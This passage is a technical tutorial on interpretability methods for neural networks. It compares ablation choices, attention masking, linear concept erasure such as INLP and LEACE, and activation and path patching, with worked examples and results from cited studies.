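M(x) is the model's normal output, M_A(x, a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. No general formula gives a*, the value of a that minimizes the average loss, so Li and Janson start from A's mean value and improve it by gradient descent.

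Zero, mean and resample ablation all use values chosen without regard to the current input, so each deletes everything the component held about that input. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it might draw, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. The best constant therefore does the least damage of any such method, and Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond that to spoofing. In the table, if the loss is the squared change in score, the best constant is 5 and gives a loss of 9, all from the missing information. Zero ablation gives a loss of 234, of which 225 is spoofing. Resampling gives a loss of 18, half of it from spoofing.

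Li and Janson measured the gap on GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss only 11.1 percent as much as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. These figures can't exceed 100 percent by design, so a comparison with a separate method is better evidence. For that comparison, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which disturbs little else. The ranking of components under this method had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under optimal ablation, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

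Using an optimal constant also gave clearer results in a search for the layers that recall facts. Li and Janson removed the subject from prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored five attention layers at a time at the last position. When they removed the subject by adding noise, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2 percent of the lost probability. When they used an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent, and the apparent effect around layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0 percent to 1.7 percent.

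Even the best constant may slightly distort what later layers compute, because every available value may represent something about the input. The constant can also make the component look unimportant by favouring a common answer. If nearly all the test answers were yes, for example, the fitted constant would push the model towards yes, so the test prompts need varied answers.

Resampling and optimal ablation can give different results that are both correct. If r in the example were +2 and −2 instead of +4 and −4, the best constant would leave every answer correct, but resampling would make half of them wrong. The model would be using the unit, since a false value can change the answer, but wouldn't need it to answer correctly, since every answer is still right when the unit is fixed at that constant.

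### Cutting a route by masking attention

Attention masking stops one position from attending to another, c, without removing either position's state. The researcher sets the match score between the first position's query and c's key to minus infinity, just before the model converts scores into weights. The weight on c becomes 0, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens over several neighbouring layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with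 the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

Deleting the state at position c affects every later position that reads c, as well as the later computation at c itself, while masking affects only one reader in the chosen layers. If deleting the state at the closing bracket ruins the answer but masking it from the "=" sign doesn't, the sum may have travelled through the "×" or the "7", or through a layer that the mask left open. When the two interventions have the same effect, they identify a route. In the protein model, cutting one attention head's access to the start marker had almost the same effect as removing the head.

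Masking also differs from zeroing the value that a position supplies. Suppose the "=" sign gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three positions whose values, reduced to single numbers, are 10, 2 and 1. It reads 5.8. Zeroing the first value leaves the weights alone and lowers the reading to 0.8. Masking the first position changes the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 1.6. In general, for a weight α and a value v,

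change from zeroing = αv, and change from masking = α(v − v̄),

where v̄ is the weighted average of the values still being read. It follows, as *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) shows, that masking disturbs the reading less than zeroing only when v is closer to v̄ than to zero.

An intervention with a smaller immediate effect can have a larger final effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared masking and zeroing the start marker in a model that controls a robot. Masking changed what attention read by more on average (5.67 against 2.96), but it changed the robot's actions less in all 15 starting situations. The reweighting therefore can't have reduced the effect on actions simply by making up for the lost contribution, and the explanation must lie later in the computation.

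Many models direct attention to the first token when it isn't needed elsewhere, so masking that token may itself disrupt the model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) therefore blocks attention to all tokens except the first and the current one, to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

### How much the choice matters

The choice of ablation has most effect on tests of circuits, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores this as

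faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)],

where m is the measure of performance and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. The replacement value affects both the circuit's score and the zero point of the scale.

Miller and colleagues re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit for the name-completion task. The original study had reported that the circuit preserved 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating single connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Some reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. On the same runs, averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave a much higher figure than computing one percentage from the average logit differences.

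Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should have been clear. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so under that method the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

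Work since then suggests that the choice of ablation method matters less when researchers remove a few components with large effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on grade-school mathematics by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 points with mean ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn "off-by-one" addition from examples. Zero ablation, mean ablation and the study's own method all made the model revert to ordinary addition on every problem.

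Different replacement values no longer give similar results when researchers replace most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits using values from corrupted prompts and then tested them with mean values. On a code-documentation task, circuits in two models fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the network's connections. The replacement value also affects methods for ranking components. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well with values from another input did much worse with zeros.

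More recently, Kousar and Zia tested whether the damage from removing a component depends on what the component computed. They took the change that mean ablation makes to the residual stream and shuffled its entries, which keeps the change's size and location but scrambles its content. In the smallest MambaVision image classifier, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the comparison can detect when content matters.

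Resampling would not have exposed the problem, because it gave almost the same ranking of MambaVision's blocks as mean ablation (a correlation of 0.96). It did somewhat more damage, which Kousar and Zia attribute to a change about √2 times as large. The result does not mean that the blocks compute nothing useful. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' alignment with one another.

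### Which replacement answers which question

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Can these components produce the answer with nothing from the others? | Zero for all the others |
| Does it matter which input the state came from? | Resample from the task's prompts |
| Which of many sites deserve a closer look? | Mean over the task's prompts, as a cheap first pass |
| How well could the model do without the state's information? | Optimal constant |
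| Does one position need to read another directly? | Attention mask over the chosen layers |
| Is the damage more than any change of this size would cause? | Shuffled change of the same size |

Zeroing suits the first question because it also removes what all the prompts have in common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) used it this way on a model with GPT-2 small's design. Eight components were enough to produce the model's next token when every other component at that position was set to zero, but eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions.

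If a model's answers stay the same when a state is replaced with even one value chosen without regard to the input, the model did not need the state's information on those prompts. This conclusion requires that the answers vary across prompts and that the other routes were open as the claim specifies. The model may still normally use the state, since self-repair may have preserved the answers. If the answers fail under zero ablation or resampling, the substituted value may have caused the failure, rather than the loss of the state's information, so the researcher should check whether they also fail with an optimal constant.

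Tests that use random replacements need several draws. In the largest MambaVision model, the content of three blocks seemed to matter after one shuffle, but after ten shuffles it no longer seemed to matter for any of them.

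## Removing one variable from a state

Replacing the whole vector at the closing bracket removes all the information in it. To test a single variable, such as whether the sum in "(34 + 52) × 7 =" is even, a researcher has to erase that variable and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Most methods use linear classifiers to find what to erase.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest method is projection. A linear probe scores a state h by its dot product with a weight vector. If w is that vector scaled to length 1, then

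h′ = h − (h · w)w

sets the coordinate along w to zero and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the coordinate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11w gives h′ = (−1.6, 1.2), whose dot product with w is zero. After the projection the probe gives every state the same score.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this projection doesn't remove the variable from the state. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a large drop in accuracy that the network needed the variable, or from a drop near zero that it didn't, although they often make both inferences. Suppose y is 0 or 1 and the state stores it twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, projection gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe can no longer recover y, but a new probe trained on h′ recovers it perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the answer depends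 on which copy the later layers read.

| Later layers read | Effect on the answer | Is y still in the state? |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy | Accuracy collapses | Yes |
| The second copy | None | Yes |

The collapse shows that the network relies on the first coordinate, but it doesn't show how well the network would perform without y, because y is still present. The zero drop doesn't show this either, because the later layers were reading y all along.

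Jiang checked for this in small four-layer networks, including transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The networks learned three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in a transformer on the bracket task, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba model on parity. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value. For variables with more than two values, the probe used several directions, and deleting all of them made no difference either.

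### Deleting until no linear probe works

If one deletion leaves the variable readable, the obvious remedy is to keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the states.
2. Project the states onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains the vectors that its weights map to zero.
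3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again, until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.
4. Combine the projections into one matrix P, and replace h with Ph.

For a two-valued variable, each round removes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender associations from a set of word vectors, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent.

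In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what a network depends on. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's final states and measured how well BERT could still predict the words of a sentence. Before the erasure, BERT's accuracy was 94 percent when it could see the words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
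|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but erasing that information made no difference to the predictions. Across the properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. The most convincing positive result is the one for coarse part of speech, because random deletion did much less harm than erasing that property. The top row shows little, since BERT's states have only 768 dimensions and deleting almost any 738 of them would ruin the predictions.

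Elazar and colleagues used a second control to test whether the erasure had also removed other information. They supplied the true labels alongside the erased states and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy returned to 97.3 percent for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed more than intended. This control is somewhat lenient, because adding labels to intact states also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

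Erasing coarse part-of-speech information also affected some kinds of words more than others. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, the erasure cut its accuracy from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns.

### LEACE

INLP may delete hundreds of directions, many of which carry other information. *LEACE* (2023) avoids this with a theorem: no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the variable. (This holds for the usual training losses, which are convex.) It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and the method, least-squares concept erasure, does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the states:

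r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean state. The matrix W whitens the states, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. P picks out the directions along which the whitened states correlate with the variable, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from h. In Jiang's example, the average state is (0, 0) when y is 0 and (1, 1) when y is 1. If the two values are equally common, LEACE moves every state to (0.5, 0.5), which removes both copies at once.

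*MidSteer* (2026) proves that using ordinary projection to delete the direction between two class averages is equivalent to LEACE when the states are already centred and whitened. Even without whitening, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single deletion, called mean projection, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

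The choice of method can change the conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 after subtracting the damage from random deletions, which suggests that the peak at layer 6 came from the number of dimensions INLP deleted. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the three methods on three properties. For two of the properties, random deletions did more damage than INLP, but they never did more than LEACE or mean projection. The paper recommends trying mean projection first because it takes less computation.

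A variable erased at one layer can reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) suggest in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* that BERT also encodes such properties nonlinearly, so later layers can make them linearly readable again.

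*LEACE* deals with this by erasing the variable at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to states that the earlier erasures have already changed. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

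### What full erasure changed

Jiang also replaced the single deletion with INLP and compared it with deleting random subspaces of the same size. The measure was the relative drop,

(normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance).

The main test used two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Deleting one probe direction from any layer had reduced their relative accuracy by at most 0.04 and 0.002, respectively. Erasing up to 256 directions reduced it by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. Most of their performance therefore depended on information that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was deleted. A relative drop of 0.71 would take a model from 98 percent accuracy to 64 percent, where guessing gives 50.

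The small networks gave similar results. In Jiang's main results on parity and permutations, removing one direction caused a drop of at most 4.9 percent. Erasure caused relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces never caused a drop above 0.039. The single-direction figures are less certain, though, because a control experiment in the same study produced drops of 19 and 32 percent for two of the architectures on parity. The refitted probes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the size of the drop.

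One small Mamba model was an exception. It still solved the task after Jiang deleted 23 directions, even though a new probe for parity then scored 0.514, barely above chance. So the model did not need linearly readable parity at that layer, though it may have had the same information in nonlinear form.

The results for pretrained models have two weaknesses. Erasure reached chance in only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models across the parity and bracket tasks, so Jiang treats the measured drops as a lower bound on the drops that complete erasure would cause. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

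### Checks before reading the result

The easiest check is to train a new probe on the altered states. If it can still decode the variable, the deletion can't show whether the network depends on that variable.

Comparing with random subspaces matters most when many dimensions are deleted. In the small transformer on the bracket task, deleting 100 targeted dimensions out of 128 gave a relative drop of 0.93, but deleting 100 random ones gave 0.59. With 32 dimensions, the drops were 0.83 and 0.04, a much clearer difference. Jiang therefore compares networks with the same number of directions deleted, even if some networks need more deleted to erase the variable fully.

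The researcher should also measure how much the states vary along the deleted direction. Probes often train on standardised states, in which each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation. To apply the probe's direction to the original states, one must divide its weights by the same standard deviations, which favours coordinates that barely vary. For example, if the probe gives equal weight to two coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the converted direction is proportional to (0.1, 10). This is almost exactly the second coordinate, so deleting it hardly changes the state. For Mamba-130M on parity, the states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the tiny drop from deleting that single direction was uninformative. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the variance is less than three times that of a random direction.

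The probe and the deletion must also act on the same vector. Mamba's software returns each block's output separately from the residual stream, so the returned stream doesn't yet include that output. A probe trained on the returned stream therefore doesn't match a deletion made in the complete one. The two streams differed by 31 percent of the vector's length in the middle of the network and by over 90 percent at the ends. An earlier analysis with this mismatch suggested that no single layer of pretrained Mamba was sensitive to the deletion. With the mismatch corrected, one layer showed a relative drop of 46 percent.

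### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

Jiang deleted the probe's direction at each layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on the bracket task. The largest effect was not at the layer where the probe worked best, so testing only that layer would have missed it.

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative drop there | Most damaging layer | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
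| Pythia-160M (layers 0 to 11) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (layers 0 to 23) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M (layers 0 to 23) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Each of these deletions removes a single direction, so they measure how sensitive each layer is to losing that direction, not whether the network needs the variable there. The gap also doesn't appear on every task. On parity, Pythia-160M had both peaks at its last layer. In BERT, where the variable was fully erased, the order is reversed. *LEACE* reports that probe accuracy for parts of speech is highest in earlier layers, while erasing them does the most damage at layer 11. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene.

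When several layers tie for the best probe score, the choice of "best" layer can be arbitrary. In Jiang's small Mamba model on brackets, layer 2 was chosen in some training runs and layer 3 in others. The relative drop was 0.12 to 0.14 at layer 2 and zero at layer 3. Averaging these results would have made the difference between layers look like a difference between the trained models. Jiang uses the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best score.

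### Erasing correlated variables

Comparing against random subspaces can't show whether the erasure also removed a different variable that the network needs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that erasure can remove other variables even when the target variable has its own separate direction.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of a state encodes a concept and the second encodes what the task requires. Most states are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few are (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate always gives the concept, so a probe could ignore the second. But many classifiers are trained to keep the two classes as far as possible from the boundary between them. The nearest states are at distance 1 from the boundary if the probe uses only the first coordinate, and 1.41 if it weights both equally, so it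 learns the diagonal direction. Projecting that direction out moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). A network that used only the second coordinate would then fail on most inputs, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues reproduced this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained it to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so it couldn't learn to rely on negation. They then froze the classifier and used INLP to erase information about whether negation was present. Whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for the erasure, accuracy eventually fell to chance. In a synthetic task, stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem, because the partly erased states could make a classifier depend more on the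 concept being erased than it had before.

LEACE has the same problem, because it must equalise the average of every coordinate, including those the task needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE that preserves the covariance between the states and the task label. Researchers can also reduce the problem by fitting the eraser on data in which the two variables are uncorrelated. In arithmetic, for example, they can choose problems in which the size of the addends is unrelated to whether the sum is even.

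### What linear erasure leaves behind

A state can encode a variable that no linear probe can detect. Suppose the state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the sum is even, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is odd, all equally often. The average state is (0, 0) for both even and odd sums, so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for even sums and −1 for odd ones, and an MLP in a later layer could compute this product. In real word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance.

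If accuracy stays high after linear erasure, the network may be using a nonlinear encoding of the variable. Jiang found that before erasure, nonlinear probes did at most 0.75 points better than linear ones at the main layers of the small networks, so the linear probes were missing little. Linear erasure could still leave a nonlinear copy of the same information.

Nonlinear erasure is much harder. Some methods block one type of nonlinear probe but do not work well against others. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all types of nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

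### How reliable are these methods?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks] the door", in which BERT must match the verb to "boy" and ignore "keys". After changing the state that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, they applied separately trained probes. Completeness measures how fully the edit had the intended effect on the subject's number, and selectivity measures how little it affected the number of the other noun. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either one is low. In BERT's last layer, at each method's best setting, they found:

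| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches them, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the state across their boundaries instead of removing the difference between classes. Canby and colleagues found that, in layers 1 to 9, the most reliable methods were those that use a nonlinear probe to switch the variable's value. They did not test LEACE.

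They conclude that the serious problems mostly affect deletion, and that critics were wrong to dismiss all interventions based on probes. They also object that earlier criticism concerned what a model could be fine-tuned to use, rather than what it already uses. This objection only partly applies to Kumar and colleagues, because they fine-tuned their classifiers for the task but kept them frozen during the erasure.

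Deletion may also score low on completeness because it creates states unlike those the probe was trained on, an explanation Canby and colleagues consider likely. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English noun lacks number, so a state without number matches no real sentence. The probe may give a confident but meaningless answer for such a state, which would count as incomplete erasure. Jiang's check avoids this problem by training the new probe on the altered states. However, the network's later layers are not retrained on them, so unfamiliar states may still cause some of the damage.

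Switching a value instead of deleting it reduces this problem but doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer to solve Sudoku and found directions that encode whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. When the network was about to place a digit, they changed its state along these directions to indicate that the digit was already there. The network's top choice changed in 99 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the network uses the directions, but not that it needs them, because false information can cause an error even in a network that would have answered correctly without the information.

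## Swapping in a state from another prompt

Unlike ablation, patching gives a site the state it had on another prompt, called the donor, so the researcher knows what the new state should contain. If the state at the closing bracket of "(34 + 52) × 7 =" passes on the sum, then swapping in the state from "(34 + 53) × 7 =" should change the answer from 602 to 609. Damage can cause many different wrong answers, so it will rarely produce the one the researcher predicted.

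### Running a patch

Suppose the clean prompt is "(34 + 52) × 7 =" and the corrupted prompt is "(34 + 53) × 7 =", which differs in one number.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the state at the chosen site.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the scores.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the site with the saved state, and let the later layers compute as usual.
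4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two prompts the patch recovered.

Suppose the measure is the logit of 602 minus the logit of 609, and that it is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.6.

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Recovery can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean run, or fall below 0 if it pushes the model further away from it. In this example the model prefers 602 once recovery passes 3/7, or about 0.43, so a recovery of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 percent of answers came back. When the clean and corrupted scores are close, the denominator is almost zero and the ratio is mostly noise, so such pairs are best left out.

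This patch restores a clean state in the corrupted run, so it tests sufficiency. The necessity test puts a corrupted state into the clean run, and the share of the difference lost is (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

The two directions can identify different parts of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output in a run on random words brings "Prize" back, because the saved value already reflects everything upstream. Restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. In the other direction, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word stops the network from producing "Prize". A sufficient state may therefore only be a point that the information passes through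 after earlier components have computed it.

The difference between the donor prompt and the original determines what a patch tests. If the original is "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds states that depend on the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds states that depend on the language. Neither patch will find a component that represents only that the answer is a place, because that is true of the original and both donors. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences when searching for relevant sites. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute.

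*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) includes several controls that suit most patching experiments. The model's task is to follow a chain of facts about made-up entities. Patching the same activations at a random position measures how much disruption any patch causes. Using a donor entity from an unrelated problem tests whether the effect depends on the donor's content. Patching after the model has answered checks the code, since it should change nothing. The positive control is to patch the fact itself where it appears in the prompt.

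### Path patching

An ordinary patch can affect every later component. Path patching sends the change to only one receiver. The researcher first computes what the receiver's input would be if the sender took its donor value and the other components kept their original values, then gives that input to the receiver alone.

Patching a single path can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

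In the Nobel network, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring "Prize" back. But to keep "Prize" in a clean run while corrupting everything else, the researcher must leave both of those connections and the one from the head to the neuron intact.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Patching can also test whether a model uses a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, for instance S = a + b followed by answer = S × c, and specifies which state is supposed to hold S. An interchange intervention copies that state from a run on a source prompt into a run on a base prompt, and the causal model predicts the resulting answer.

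Take "(34 + 52) × 7 =" as the base and "(20 + 11) × 3 =" as the source. If the swapped state holds the sum in parentheses, the network should answer 31 × 7 = 217. The prompts' own answers are 602 and 93, so a state that only stored the source's final answer couldn't produce 217. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

The variable may occupy only a few directions of the state. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the swap for that case as

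r(new) = (I − QᵀQ) r(base) + QᵀQ r(source).

The rows of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The formula takes the coordinates along those rows from the source and everything else from the base. Suppose Q has a single row, (0.6, 0.8), the base state is (5, 10) and the source state is (5, 0). The base's coordinate along that row is 11 and the source's is 3, so the new state is (5, 10) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 3.6). Its coordinate along the row is 3, as in the source, and its perpendicular part is the same as in the base.

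Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns Q by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions until the outputs after the swap match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible. Because DAS optimises the same match that it reports as accuracy, the researcher has to measure accuracy on new prompt pairs. Even then, a high score may come from directions that the network doesn't normally use.

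Some evidence suggests that variables found this way matter in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar kinds of prompts correctly. They took the variable's state from the new prompt, put it into prompts the model was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Predicting from the swaps improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84 percent over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or probes on states with no known causal role.

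### Base-digit extraction

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat applied probes, attention masks and patches to the same small networks, and the patches overturned the explanation that the probes had suggested. The task is to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right, the answer is

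y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15 and the digit at position 2 is 0. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on pairs of number and base that they had not seen in training.

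The formula suggests an algorithm that raises B to the power D, divides N by the result, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes recovered all of these quantities in plausible places. The table gives R², the share of a quantity's variation that a regression explains.

| Quantity | Most readable at | R² from the state | R² from raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
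| N / B^D, before or after rounding | position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final answer | position predicting the second answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column shows that the probes weren't just doing the arithmetic themselves. Some of the quantities were already readable in untrained networks, but training increased readability. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network computes the quotient at D's position and sends it to the positions that produce the answer.

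Darade and Thorat then masked the attention from those output positions to D's position. Masking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04 percent, but also masking it in layer 1 reduced accuracy to 35.06 percent. Layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produces, so the most important reading happens before the quotient is most readable. The test didn't establish what the output positions read, because the quotient was already highly readable in the earliest states.

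They took the keys and values at D's position from a donor prompt and supplied them only to the output positions, leaving the state at D's position unchanged. When they did this at layer 1 alone, with donors that differed only in D, 67.63 percent of answers switched to the donor's answer and 25.11 percent stayed the same. The switch rate ranged from 42.72 to 81.13 percent across the three networks.

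The decisive test patched every layer and used three kinds of donor. Suppose the prompt has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, which gives 15, and the donor changes only N, to 100, so its quotient is 6.25 and its answer is 6. If the output positions read the quotient from D's position, the patched network should answer 6. If they read only D, which is the same in both prompts, it should still answer 15.

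| Donor differs in | Answers that stayed the same | Answers that switched to the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

Every donor prompt had a different answer from the prompt its state was patched into, so a change to the donor's answer would have been visible. The output positions get the digit position from the patched state but nothing that depends on the number or the base, even though a probe can decode the quotient from that state almost perfectly.

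The patches tested only whether the output positions used the quotient stored at D, since no other positions come after D in the test prompts. The network may still compute a quotient elsewhere, most plausibly at the output positions, whose internal workings Darade and Thorat did not analyse. They did search for a small set of attention links that could do the task alone. With about 20 percent of the candidate links, the networks still reached 93.40 percent accuracy. In these reduced networks, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes and were combined only there. This is evidence against a quotient being computed earlier, but such a search finds one sufficient set of links and can't rule out others.

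### Two-hop recall

In questions that chain two facts, by contrast, changing the intermediate step does change the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out "Texas", or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

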